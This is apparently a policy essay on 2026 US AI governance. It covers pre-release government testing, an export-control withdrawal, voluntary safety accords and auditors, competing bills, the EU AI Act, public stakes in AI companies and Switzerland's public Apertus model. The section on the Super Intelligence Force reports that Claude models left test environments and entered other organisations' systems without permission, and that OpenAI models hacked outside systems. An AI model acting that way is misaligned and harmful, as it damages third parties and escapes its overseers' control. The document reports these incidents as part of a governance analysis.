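The order does not authorise any licence or permit for new models. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers kept control over release timing and the government had no veto.

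On 12 June, ten days after the signing, an export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government lifted the directive on 30 June. Export-control law allows officials to require a licence before a company supplies certain technology to foreigners, and letting a foreigner use it inside the United States can also count as an export. A developer that sells a model over the internet and employs engineers from many countries may have few ways to obey such an order other than switching the model off.

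WilmerHale had read the June order correctly, but a voluntary programme leaves the government's other powers in place. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists several that could put pressure on a developer, including export controls, government purchasing and research funding. That summer, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages, a practice in which a developer gives a model to a limited group first and widens access later. Staging is sensible for a model with strong hacking skills. After what had happened to Anthropic, it was also prudent business, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive influenced OpenAI.

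### A framework that few people have read

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and showed it to selected companies. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the test and the threshold for covered models were classified, though the order had not required officials to keep the framework itself secret. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cited a source who said only a handful of companies were present.

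Most of what is known comes from people at those meetings who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge. The framework covers only closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define the last two criteria.

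Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers would then examine nearly the same product that customers get, which makes the results more relevant. But they would report any problems after the company had already scheduled its launch and promised the model to customers.

The framework exempts all open-weight models. This is hard to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release matters more for an open model. The best argument for the exemption is that covering these models would achieve little. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese and very unlikely to give the NSA their unreleased models, so a rule would mostly burden the few American developers who compete with them. That argument gets weaker as American open models improve. The government has to test foreign open models after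 publication, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Accidents during testing prompted the next push. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A government check shortly before release cannot prevent damage that a model causes while its developer is still testing it.

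On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short accord at the White House. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI arm. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among them. The accord describes four layers of control:

- controls inside the company to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release
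- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The article also mentions a New York Times report, published the same day, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had something like the second layer, but no one who could make its executives heed the warnings.

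Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force or SI Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as its heads. Clayton is the chair, and Ferguson is a vice chair alongside Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, and Scott Kupor. The force held its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, ending in mid-February 2027.

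The Super Intelligence Force is a committee of officials, not a regulator. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force's leaders told the companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but named no penalty.

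CAISI's position is less clear than it was. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to two of Trump's advisers. Closer ties to the president could give the testers more influence over a release, but could also make it harder for them to report findings he would not want to hear.

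*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is softer, because the companies only "aim" to hold a meeting by that date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

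Whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain day is easy to verify, but it is little evidence of the audit's quality. The pledges remain voluntary, and no date has been set for finishing an audit. The companies will also choose and pay their auditors. Credit-rating agencies worked on the same terms before 2008 and gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their financial accounts, but the law specifies who may audit, what the auditor must check and who can sue if the audit is worthless. AI audits do not yet have comparable rules, although non-profit evaluators have begun to develop methods.

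### Three bills and the European rules

Members of Congress want to replace these promises with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluation of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test | Approval before release |
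|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No licence and no binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | No general licence, but models must meet government standards and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
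| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Yes, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |

A licence and a power to block differ most when the regulator is slow or unsure. MONITOR requires approval before a model is released, so an understaffed office would delay useful products. Under the other two bills, a model can be released unless the regulator objects, so the same office would let dangerous ones through. Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm a single bad release can do. Delay seems the lesser error for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but not for a slightly better coding assistant. A regulator often has to guess which kind of model it is reviewing.

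The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in development. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which would cover at least some of the period in which the summer's accidents happened. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to maintain human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, but emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once. In the meantime, an official could stop a release without the standards meant to guide the decision.

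Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. All three bills would need the signature of a president who has resisted new AI safety rules, or enough votes to override his veto.

The European Union's AI Act already requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, give information to firms that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must also notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

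The EU does not require a licence for general-purpose models, and the developer does most of the testing itself. The Commission's power to withdraw a model resembles the power FRONTIER and the SAFE AI Act would give the US government, but it is mainly useful after a model has reached the market. European law also covers open-weight models above the systemic-risk threshold, which the White House framework exempts. However, a developer that objects to the duties can keep its model out of Europe, and the Commission has little power over a company that never sells there.

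### Anthropic's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic published its own plan in June 2026, alongside Amodei's essay on AI policy. The plan would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. It covers the same four dangers as the essay, from biological weapons to automated AI research.

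Developers above those thresholds would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results and regular risk reports, and secure their systems against spies and thieves. At least one independent evaluator would publish a review of each company's work. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeat violations. Anthropic wants safeguards against misuse of the blocking power, and wants Congress to override state laws on these risks only if the federal law is at least as strong.

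In October 2025, while he was the White House's adviser on AI, Sacks had already accused Anthropic of spreading fear as a strategy for regulatory capture and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported exempting smaller developers from California's law.

The thresholds in the June plan are a better answer than the statement about customers because the financial test protects small firms. A company that earns $500 million from AI can afford some safety staff. The compute threshold of 10²⁵ calculations does little to protect small firms. If OpenAI had put all the chips it was using in December 2025 on one job, at 40% of their peak speed, it would have passed that threshold in about four hours. A start-up with 10,000 such chips would need about a month.

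That protection could also exempt a developer that builds a dangerous model while earning and spending less than the thresholds, particularly if it learned from the leaders' models. The Chinese companies that follow a few months behind the frontier have far smaller revenues than OpenAI or Anthropic, and some might be exempt. Lower thresholds would cover them but would also make Sacks's complaint more plausible. Regulators could avoid this trade-off by basing the threshold on what a model can do, but then they would have to test a small company's model to find out whether the law applied.

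Sacks's charge is harder to dismiss for open-weight models. A safety standard might require a developer to monitor its users or keep safeguards in place. Anthropic can do both because it runs its models on computers it controls, but the publisher of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded it, and would fail the standard at any size above the threshold. Fortune reports that smaller and open-source developers already fear that government safety frameworks will entrench closed models. Anthropic could sincerely believe such a standard was necessary and still profit from it, so examining its motives will not show whether the standard is good.

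The lighter American rules also show signs of industry influence. Technology leaders reportedly got the May order postponed, the review period then shrank by two thirds, and officials showed the framework to a small group of companies. Companies can capture a regulator by persuading it to ask very little of them, as well as through the more familiar route of rules that keep competitors out. Concerns about capture therefore apply to the private meetings as well as to Anthropic's plan.

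### Voluntary or binding powers?

Under the voluntary agreements, five competing developers let the government examine unreleased models, often without safeguards, and CAISI could start work at once instead of waiting for Congress. NIST says the agreements can adapt as AI changes. A law that fixed its tests in 2024 might have missed the hacking skills that mattered in 2026. Engineers may also speak more freely to a tester who can't punish them.

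The companies have given up little by cooperating. They get free expertise, a good reputation and early notice of the government's concerns, and they keep the final decision. The arrangement is weakest when a developer believes a month's delay will make it lose the lead, which is also when it is most tempted to overlook a bad result. A rule that binds every developer reduces this temptation because rivals have to wait too.

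The United States also no longer relies only on voluntary testing, since the June directive was compulsory. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, companies already need government approval in practice, but have no published criteria, deadline or clear way to appeal. That is bad for safety, because nobody can say what a model has to do to pass, and it leaves room for favouritism. When the administration issued the directive, it was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models. Even if the directive was justified, a company with a grievance could easily believe it was not.

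A good law would narrow this discretion by specifying which risks justify a block, what evidence an official needs, how long a block lasts before it must be renewed, and which court can overturn it. Anthropic, which had more reason than most companies to want such limits, proposes them in its plan. They would also slow the government down, and a developer with good lawyers could use an appeal to get a dangerous model released. An emergency power that expires after a few weeks unless a judge extends it would be a reasonable compromise, provided the testers have enough staff to make their case in that time.

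### Secret or published results?

Some secrecy helps testing. If CAISI published its questions, developers could train their models on them, as some probably have with public benchmarks, and the scores would become a poor measure of what the models can do. A full report on a biological test or a working jailbreak would also help the people that testing is supposed to stop. And companies would share less if their trade secrets might end up in a public document.

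None of these reasons explains everything the White House has kept secret. Knowing who the "trusted partners" are, or whether they can include foreign governments, would not help a developer cheat. Keeping the threshold secret is more understandable, because publishing it might reveal to an adversary which hacking skills the NSA considers dangerous, but the secrecy also prevents a growing company from working out for itself whether it is covered. Axios reported that firms not invited to the August meeting still did not know what the framework contained.

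Secrecy also protects the testers from criticism. If CAISI missed something that a university team found in a week, nobody could ask why. If CAISI warned a company about a model and the company released it anyway, neither the public nor a hospital deciding whether to buy it would have any way of knowing. Testers can evidently publish useful results without giving instructions to attackers. In its report on jailbreaks, the UK institute disclosed that every system had failed but did not explain how to break any of them.

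For each model release, governments could publish a notice stating when the testing took place, how much access and time the testers had, which risks they examined, what they concluded, and whether the developer followed their advice. The test questions and methods of attack could stay secret. Some companies might withdraw from a voluntary scheme to avoid an unfavourable notice on launch day, so a government that wants to publish notices about every frontier developer will probably have to make the testing compulsory.

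## Should the public own part of the AI companies?

A power to block dangerous models would still leave private owners with the developers' profits and the choice of who runs each company. In 2026 several politicians and executives proposed that the public should also own shares in AI companies. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, while Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, wants the public to own half of every large AI company in the country.

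### Profits and votes

Public ownership could give people a share of the money AI makes, or a say in how companies develop it. Sanders argues for both in his New York Times article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. Whether owning shares provides either depends on the rights that come with them.

A public owner can make money from its shares by collecting dividends, which are cash payments to shareholders, or by selling shares that have gone up. The board of directors decides whether to pay dividends, and companies that spend all they have on growth usually don't. If the owner sells shares, it owns less of the company.

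A public owner needs votes to influence the company. Shareholders elect directors and approve large changes such as mergers, but they do not vote on model releases. Board seats are more useful, because directors choose the chief executive, approve the budget and see confidential plans.

Money and influence don't have to go together: Anthropic's trust has votes without profits, and Amazon and Google have nearly the reverse.

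### Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the Senate on 18 June. It would create a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state owns and runs for its citizens, to hold shares in AI companies. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. But it specifies many details that other proposals leave open, and some of them matter more than the headline figure of 50%.

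The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and other hardware inside them, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. These companies include Nvidia and the big cloud companies as well as the frontier developers. They may also include software firms that only resell someone else's model, because the bill covers distributing models as well as developing them.

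A company that also has other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. Google, for instance, would have to split its AI work from search and advertising. AT&T's break-up in the 1980s took two years. Amazon and Google would apparently have to move their shares in Anthropic into their new AI companies or give them up. But data centres count as AI, so a cloud business and a model developer could stay in the same company, and the separation would not reduce the concentration that comes from combining them.

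Each AI company would then pay a tax in newly issued shares, enough for the fund to own half the company. Suppose an investor owns 10 of a company's 100 shares. The company issues 100 more and gives them all to the fund. The investor still has 10 shares but now owns 5% of the company instead of 10%. The company has paid no cash and has as many chips and engineers as before. The existing shareholders bear the whole cost, because each of their shares now represents half as much of the company.

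To give a new shareholder a stake *s*, a company with *N* shares has to issue *sN*/(1 − *s*) new ones. A 5% stake would take about 5.3 new shares for every 100 existing ones and would reduce an investor's 10% holding to 9.5%. A company that underpaid Sanders's tax would owe the fund a 60% stake, or 150 new shares for every 100 existing ones.

The bill also taxes later share issues, although Sanders's office calls it a one-time tax. Each time a company sold a share to an investor or paid an employee in stock, it would have to give the fund another share free. Suppose the company with 200 shares wants to raise money by selling a tenth of itself. It would sell 25 shares and give 25 to the fund, for a total of 250. The fund would still own 50%, while the original owners would drop from 50% to 40%. Normally the fund's stake would shrink too. This matters a good deal because AI companies raise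 so much of their money from investors. The bill would also halve the value of the shares that companies use to keep researchers, and its rules against moving a company abroad would not stop staff from leaving.

### Commissioners and directors

A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate the members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. Besides a chair and a vice-chair, the commission would include one representative each for labour and for public safety or national security, and people with experience of public funds, AI and privacy. No more than four members could belong to the same party. Members could not own shares in AI companies, or work for one in the two years before their term or the five years after it.

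The commission would put representatives on each company's board. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, which is a much lower standard than profit. Shareholders might normally sue a director who gave up a great deal of the company's money to protect people outside the company, but the bill rules out such suits against these representatives.

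In his article, Sanders promised the public "equal representation" on each board. The bill goes further and would require the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it could not pass one if every other shareholder opposed it. Some shareholders never vote, though, so the fund would usually have a majority of the votes cast. At a company where the candidate with the most votes wins each seat, it could then fill the whole board.

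Founders would lose much of their control. If SpaceX's AI arm became a separate company with the same owners and voting rules, the tax would cut Elon Musk's share of the votes from over 80% to a little over 40%. Under the bill, the fund would receive half of every class of shares, so at Anthropic it would apparently get a duplicate of the single share that the founders control and a duplicate of the trust's single share. The bill has no rule for resolving disagreements between the holder of an original share and the holder of its duplicate.

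### OpenAI's fund and the talks with Trump

OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" of its own in April. According to Quartz (2026), the fund would invest in AI companies and distribute the gains to citizens, including people who own no other investments. Anthropic has also suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI. It wrote, in a passage the Sanders bill quotes, that such a fund could "shape the sector's behavior" as well as spread the wealth, which was the focus of OpenAI's proposal.

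Sam Altman asked to meet Sanders in early June. Altman said he could not support a 50% public stake but wanted to work with Sanders on the general idea (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). That Friday, Donald Trump told reporters that a public stake would be "almost" a partnership with the American people. Axios reported that people in the industry had been discussing stakes of 1–5% (*Trump*, 2026).

At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5% stake. Altman had raised the idea with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Tom's Hardware. Other leading developers were supposed to give similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* attributes the denial to an unnamed source, so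 it is fairly weak evidence about what Anthropic discussed.

The government had not decided what to do with the shares. Semafor reported that Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that a 2025 tax law created, while Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the plan would probably need an act of Congress, and quoted a person familiar with the talks who called them very preliminary.

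The most recent detailed accounts of the talks date from July. On 7 October the policy blogger Cameron (2026) still described an AI wealth fund as "circulating" in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, which suggests that no deal had been reached by then.

OpenAI had good self-interested reasons to make the offer. Fortune (2026) observed that a small gift of shares before a company's stock market debut costs relatively little and earns a lot of political goodwill. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

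### How much each person would get

Sanders's fund would be worth about $7 trillion, by his Senate office's estimate, and could pay out 5% of its value each year. The 5% stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. The table uses a 5% annual payout for both and a population of 340 million.

| Public stake | Value | Payout each year | Per person each year |
|---|---|---|---|
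| 50% of all the companies in the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | about $1,030 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | about $103 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | about $6 |

The Sanders fund would be about 164 times as large as the OpenAI stake. Only a factor of ten comes from asking for 50% instead of 5%, and the rest comes from including chipmakers, cloud companies and other developers. If the government divided the OpenAI shares among everyone, each person would own about $125 worth. Bessent's version would instead give nearly $600 to each of the country's roughly 73 million children.

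The $1,030 is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to pay the same amount to the owners of the other half of their shares, for a total of $700 billion a year. That is about what the big cloud companies expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. Nvidia and the cloud companies make large profits, but OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 in internal documents, according to Fortune (2026), and Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, twice its revenue.

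The fund could raise cash by selling shares, which the bill neither requires nor forbids. If it sold 5% of its holding every year to fund payments to the public, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years, and the public's voting power would fall with it. Congress would also have to approve the spending, so the bill alone would not pay anyone.

Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, they, not the government, would bear the losses. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but the payments would fall with the share prices, and a government that relied on those payments for health care or housing would have to find the money elsewhere. Alaska's oil fund, one of Sanders's models, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaska and Norway also invest their oil money across many industries, whereas Sanders's fund would start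 with only AI shares.

### What happened at Intel

The US government already owns about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. It got the shares in August 2025 in exchange for about $8.9 billion, mostly grants that Congress had set aside for chip factories under the CHIPS Act. Quartz counted at least ten such deals in Trump's second term, including this one. By July 2026 Intel's share price had risen nearly 400%, although Axios adds that chip stocks in general had also done very well.

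The stake gave the government a large profit on paper and very little formal power. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat or special right to information, and would vote with the board on most matters. The deal shows that a public stake can make money without officials running the company. It offers little evidence on whether public ownership would make a company behave better, because the government gave up most of the powers it could have used to influence Intel.

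Two weeks before the government's deal with Intel, Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over business ties to China. Tan then met Trump, the government got its shares, and Trump praised Tan. The meeting may have settled Trump's concerns, but other chief executives could easily conclude that giving the government shares earns goodwill.

US Steel is a better precedent than Intel for giving the government a say in a company's decisions. In June 2025, the government took a single "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share carries no claim on profits, but it lets the president veto certain decisions, such as closing plants early or moving production abroad. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a mill in Illinois, reportedly after Lutnick warned that Trump would use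 the veto. The government's 10% stake in Intel is not known to have changed that company's plans in this way.

### When the owner is also the regulator

OpenAI was discussing a gift of shares with the White House, which was deciding at the same time how widely OpenAI could release its most powerful models. Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a vested interest in that decision. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) had made the more general point in June that an owner has a financial reason to help its companies grow.

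A small stake would give the government little financial reason to regulate an AI company leniently. If blocking a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion, less than a thousandth of annual federal spending. The government also already collects 21% of a company's taxable profits through corporate tax, so it has a financial interest in the companies it regulates even without a stake.

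The political temptation could be greater. If the shares were in Trump Accounts, millions of parents might see their children's balances fall on the day an agency blocked a release. Alaskans have argued for years about the size of their dividend, and cutting it is politically risky. With a 50% stake, a 10% fall in share prices would cost the Sanders fund $700 billion and take about $100 off each person's yearly payment.

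Supporters can reply that a state can own a company through one body and regulate it through another. Norway owns two thirds of the oil company Equinor and regulates offshore safety through a separate agency. Sanders's commission would sit in the Treasury, apart from the testers in the Commerce Department, and its directors' duties would include public safety. This argument is reasonable for a country whose agencies are independent of one another, but weaker in the United States, where the president appoints the heads of both departments.

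A tax would avoid much of the problem, because the government would get money from every company in the industry and no single company could win favour by giving it shares. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser quoted by Axios, wrote, "JUST. TAX. THEM." The best argument for shares is that a company with no profits pays no profit tax, however much its owners gain as its value rises. A tax on AI companies' sales, or on the amount of text their models process, would raise money even from unprofitable companies, but companies would probably pass much of it on to customers.

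Public ownership could also make it harder for a government to let a company fail. OpenAI's gift would cost the public nothing at first, but a later government might rescue the company rather than tell voters that their shares were worthless. The Sanders bill forbids the fund from rescuing failing companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money.

### One owner for several rivals

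The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, predicted that Sanders's plan would end AI competition. Suppose a hospital pays Anthropic $10 million a year, and OpenAI wins the contract by offering the same service for $8 million. The hospital saves $2 million, and OpenAI's private shareholders benefit. But the fund owns half of both companies, so it loses $5 million of revenue through Anthropic and gains only $4 million through OpenAI, which gives it a reason to discourage price cuts.

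Large investment managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard already hold shares in competing companies, and economists disagree about whether this raises prices. But these managers own much less than half of each company and rarely choose its directors. Under the Sanders bill, the commission would have to promote fair competition and could not use its votes to coordinate rivals. It would also publish a record of those votes at least every three months. These rules would make an open agreement on prices difficult but would do less about directors who never push for a price cut.

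The ban on coordination also creates a problem for safety. One of the best reasons to have a common owner is that it could tell every company to delay a dangerous kind of model at once, so that none would fall behind by waiting. But the bill forbids this because it would coordinate the conduct of competing companies. The commission could ask each company separately to be careful, but each would still have reason to fear that its rivals would be less careful. An exception for safety, with a published explanation each time it is used, would make the fund much more useful.

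A stake in only one company would distort competition in another way. David Sherman of io.net, a cloud network that competes with the large providers, told Axios that such a stake would amount to a government stamp of approval. Equal stakes in all the leading developers would avoid favouring one over the others, but would still give them an advantage over newcomers in which the government owns nothing.

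### Would the commissioners follow the president?

Under the Sanders bill, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The law protecting members of the Federal Trade Commission had the same wording when Trump dismissed two of them in March 2025.

The lists of candidates are a weaker safeguard than they look. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* calls the names bipartisan, but the majority leader would supply the lists for four seats and the Speaker those for the other three. For five of the seats, they would have to consult the other party's senior member on a congressional committee, but they could ignore the advice. If the president's party controlled both chambers, it would control every list. The limit of four members from one party would still help, but a president could look for compliant people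 in the other party or among independents. The five-year terms aren't staggered, so most of the commission could come up for replacement at once.

Supporters could fairly answer that a few unelected founders make these choices now, and that the commission's votes would at least be public. Staggered terms and lists from both parties would improve the bill with little downside. But anyone who captured the commission would still gain influence over every large American AI company at once, which is more than any founder has today.

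### What a small stake would leave unchanged

A 5% stake without votes would not directly reduce concentration of control, because the same people would still appoint the directors, choose the chief executive and decide when to release a model. Even a 5% stake with ordinary votes would change little. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints its directors under the structure the company adopted in October 2025, and Anthropic's ordinary shareholders also have hardly any say.

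Wilkins and Tucker object that critics of government stakes overlook the "civic dividends" of public ownership (*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, 2026). People who own a little of OpenAI might pay more attention to what it does, but $125 worth of shares gives them little reason to read a safety report. If the shares did influence them, it might be by making them more eager for the share price to rise.

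A small stake could matter if it came with special rights. The government could ask for a seat on the board, advance notice of large training runs, or a golden share with a veto over a short list of decisions. A law could impose most of these without the government owning any shares. A board seat has one advantage over an outside regulator, since a director can object to a plan before the company has spent billions of dollars on it.

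Even a majority of the board may have less power than it appears to. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, as they were entitled to do. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, investors objected, and Altman was back within five days. Government-appointed directors would face the same difficulty if they tried to stop a release that employees wanted, especially if those employees could move to a competitor.

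## Can a government build its own advanced models?

A government that buys shares in an AI company still depends on that company to build the models, but it could build one itself instead. Switzerland did so in September 2025, when two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download, inspect and change. Apertus is useful for some public work but far behind the frontier, and people disagree about how much the gap matters.

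### What a public option is for

A public option is a publicly funded service that competes with private ones without replacing them, as a state university competes with private colleges. A publicly funded AI model could set a baseline for price, quality and conduct. Customers who disliked a company's prices or its model's answers could use the public one instead, and a public developer that respected copyright would make it harder for companies to claim that no developer can do so.

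A public model can hold down what companies charge even if few people use it. Suppose the public model costs $4 to process a certain amount of text, and a hospital would pay $2 more for a company's model because the answers are better. The company can charge up to $6 before the hospital switches. If the public model cost $20, or its answers were too poor to use, the company could ignore it.

Public AI is a broader idea that includes data and computing as well as models. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, argues that public AI should be open to everyone, serve a public purpose and be under some form of public control. It calls for at least one fully open model near the frontier at all times. The developer of a fully open model publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, which most open-weight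 developers do not do.

Few projects, if any, meet the whole definition, so the white paper ranks them on a "gradient of publicness".

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Components that a company builds and shares | PyTorch, Meta's software for building AI |
| 2 | A company's platform with a public purpose | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models |
| 3 | Public computing | The EU's AI Factories |
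| 4 | Publicly provided components, such as datasets | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech |
| 5 | A fully open system that relies on commercial compute | OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI |
| 6 | A system with public data, models and compute | Alia, from Spain's Barcelona Supercomputing Center |

Apertus came out four months after the white paper and belongs at level 6, although the supercomputer used to train it runs on Nvidia chips. South Korea's national model programme is harder to place because the state provides computing, as at level 3, but private companies lead the teams and build the models.

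The gradient helps show which parts of a project depend on a private firm. It does not measure the model's quality, and a high level does not guarantee that citizens have much say. For example, researchers rather than voters chose Apertus's training data.

### How Switzerland built Apertus

A core team of 17 people at ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, built Apertus with help from dozens of others. It comes in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, about 40% of them in languages other than English. The pre-training text covered 1,811 languages, but the team trained the models to follow instructions in only 149, so the larger number is a poor measure of how many languages they can converse in.

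The team followed stricter data rules than most developers. Many websites have a robots.txt file that tells automated programs which pages not to copy. The team applied sites' January 2025 preferences to older collections too, so it removed the pages of even those publishers that had only recently opted out. It also filtered out personal information and toxic text.

To stop the model from memorising the remaining text, the team used a technique called the Goldfish objective. It ignores some tokens when calculating the model's errors, so the model is never trained to predict every token in a passage. In tests, this largely prevented Apertus from reproducing texts word for word, even those that appeared 128 times in its training data.

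The team trained the models on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia chips, using up to 4,096 at once. Training the larger model took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, two thirds of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. OpenAI's chips in December 2025 could have done the same work in under three hours.

The main run used about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $15 million at a commercial rent of $2.50 an hour. This estimate leaves out salaries, experiments and failed runs. EPFL's *Apertus* puts the computing for the model and related research at more than 10 million chip-hours. Even if the full cost were several times higher, it would be tiny compared with what frontier developers spend.

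### How far behind is it?

The team published its own comparisons with other open models. These are some of the results for the version that follows instructions, as percentages.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Competition maths (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Swiss knowledge (SwitzerlandQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 69.6 | 30.8 | 30.6 | 67.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 77.9 | 44.3 | 35.0 | 62.2 |
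| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5 | 60.3 | 59.6 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.6 | 67.8 | 46.9 | 70.0 |

Random guessing would score about 25% on the science test, so Apertus did only slightly better than chance. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, 2024 models of about the same size, even beat Apertus on questions about Switzerland.

The restrictions on data probably explain part of the gap, but the comparison with OLMo suggests they don't explain all of it. OLMo is also fully open and is less than half the size of Apertus, yet it did better at maths and science. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models, unlike Apertus, had extra reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Apertus did beat OLMo on Swiss knowledge and several multilingual tests, where its developers had put more effort.

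The Swiss team released version 1.5 in July 2026. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, it is the original network trained further, and can now process images and audio and reason before answering. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026).

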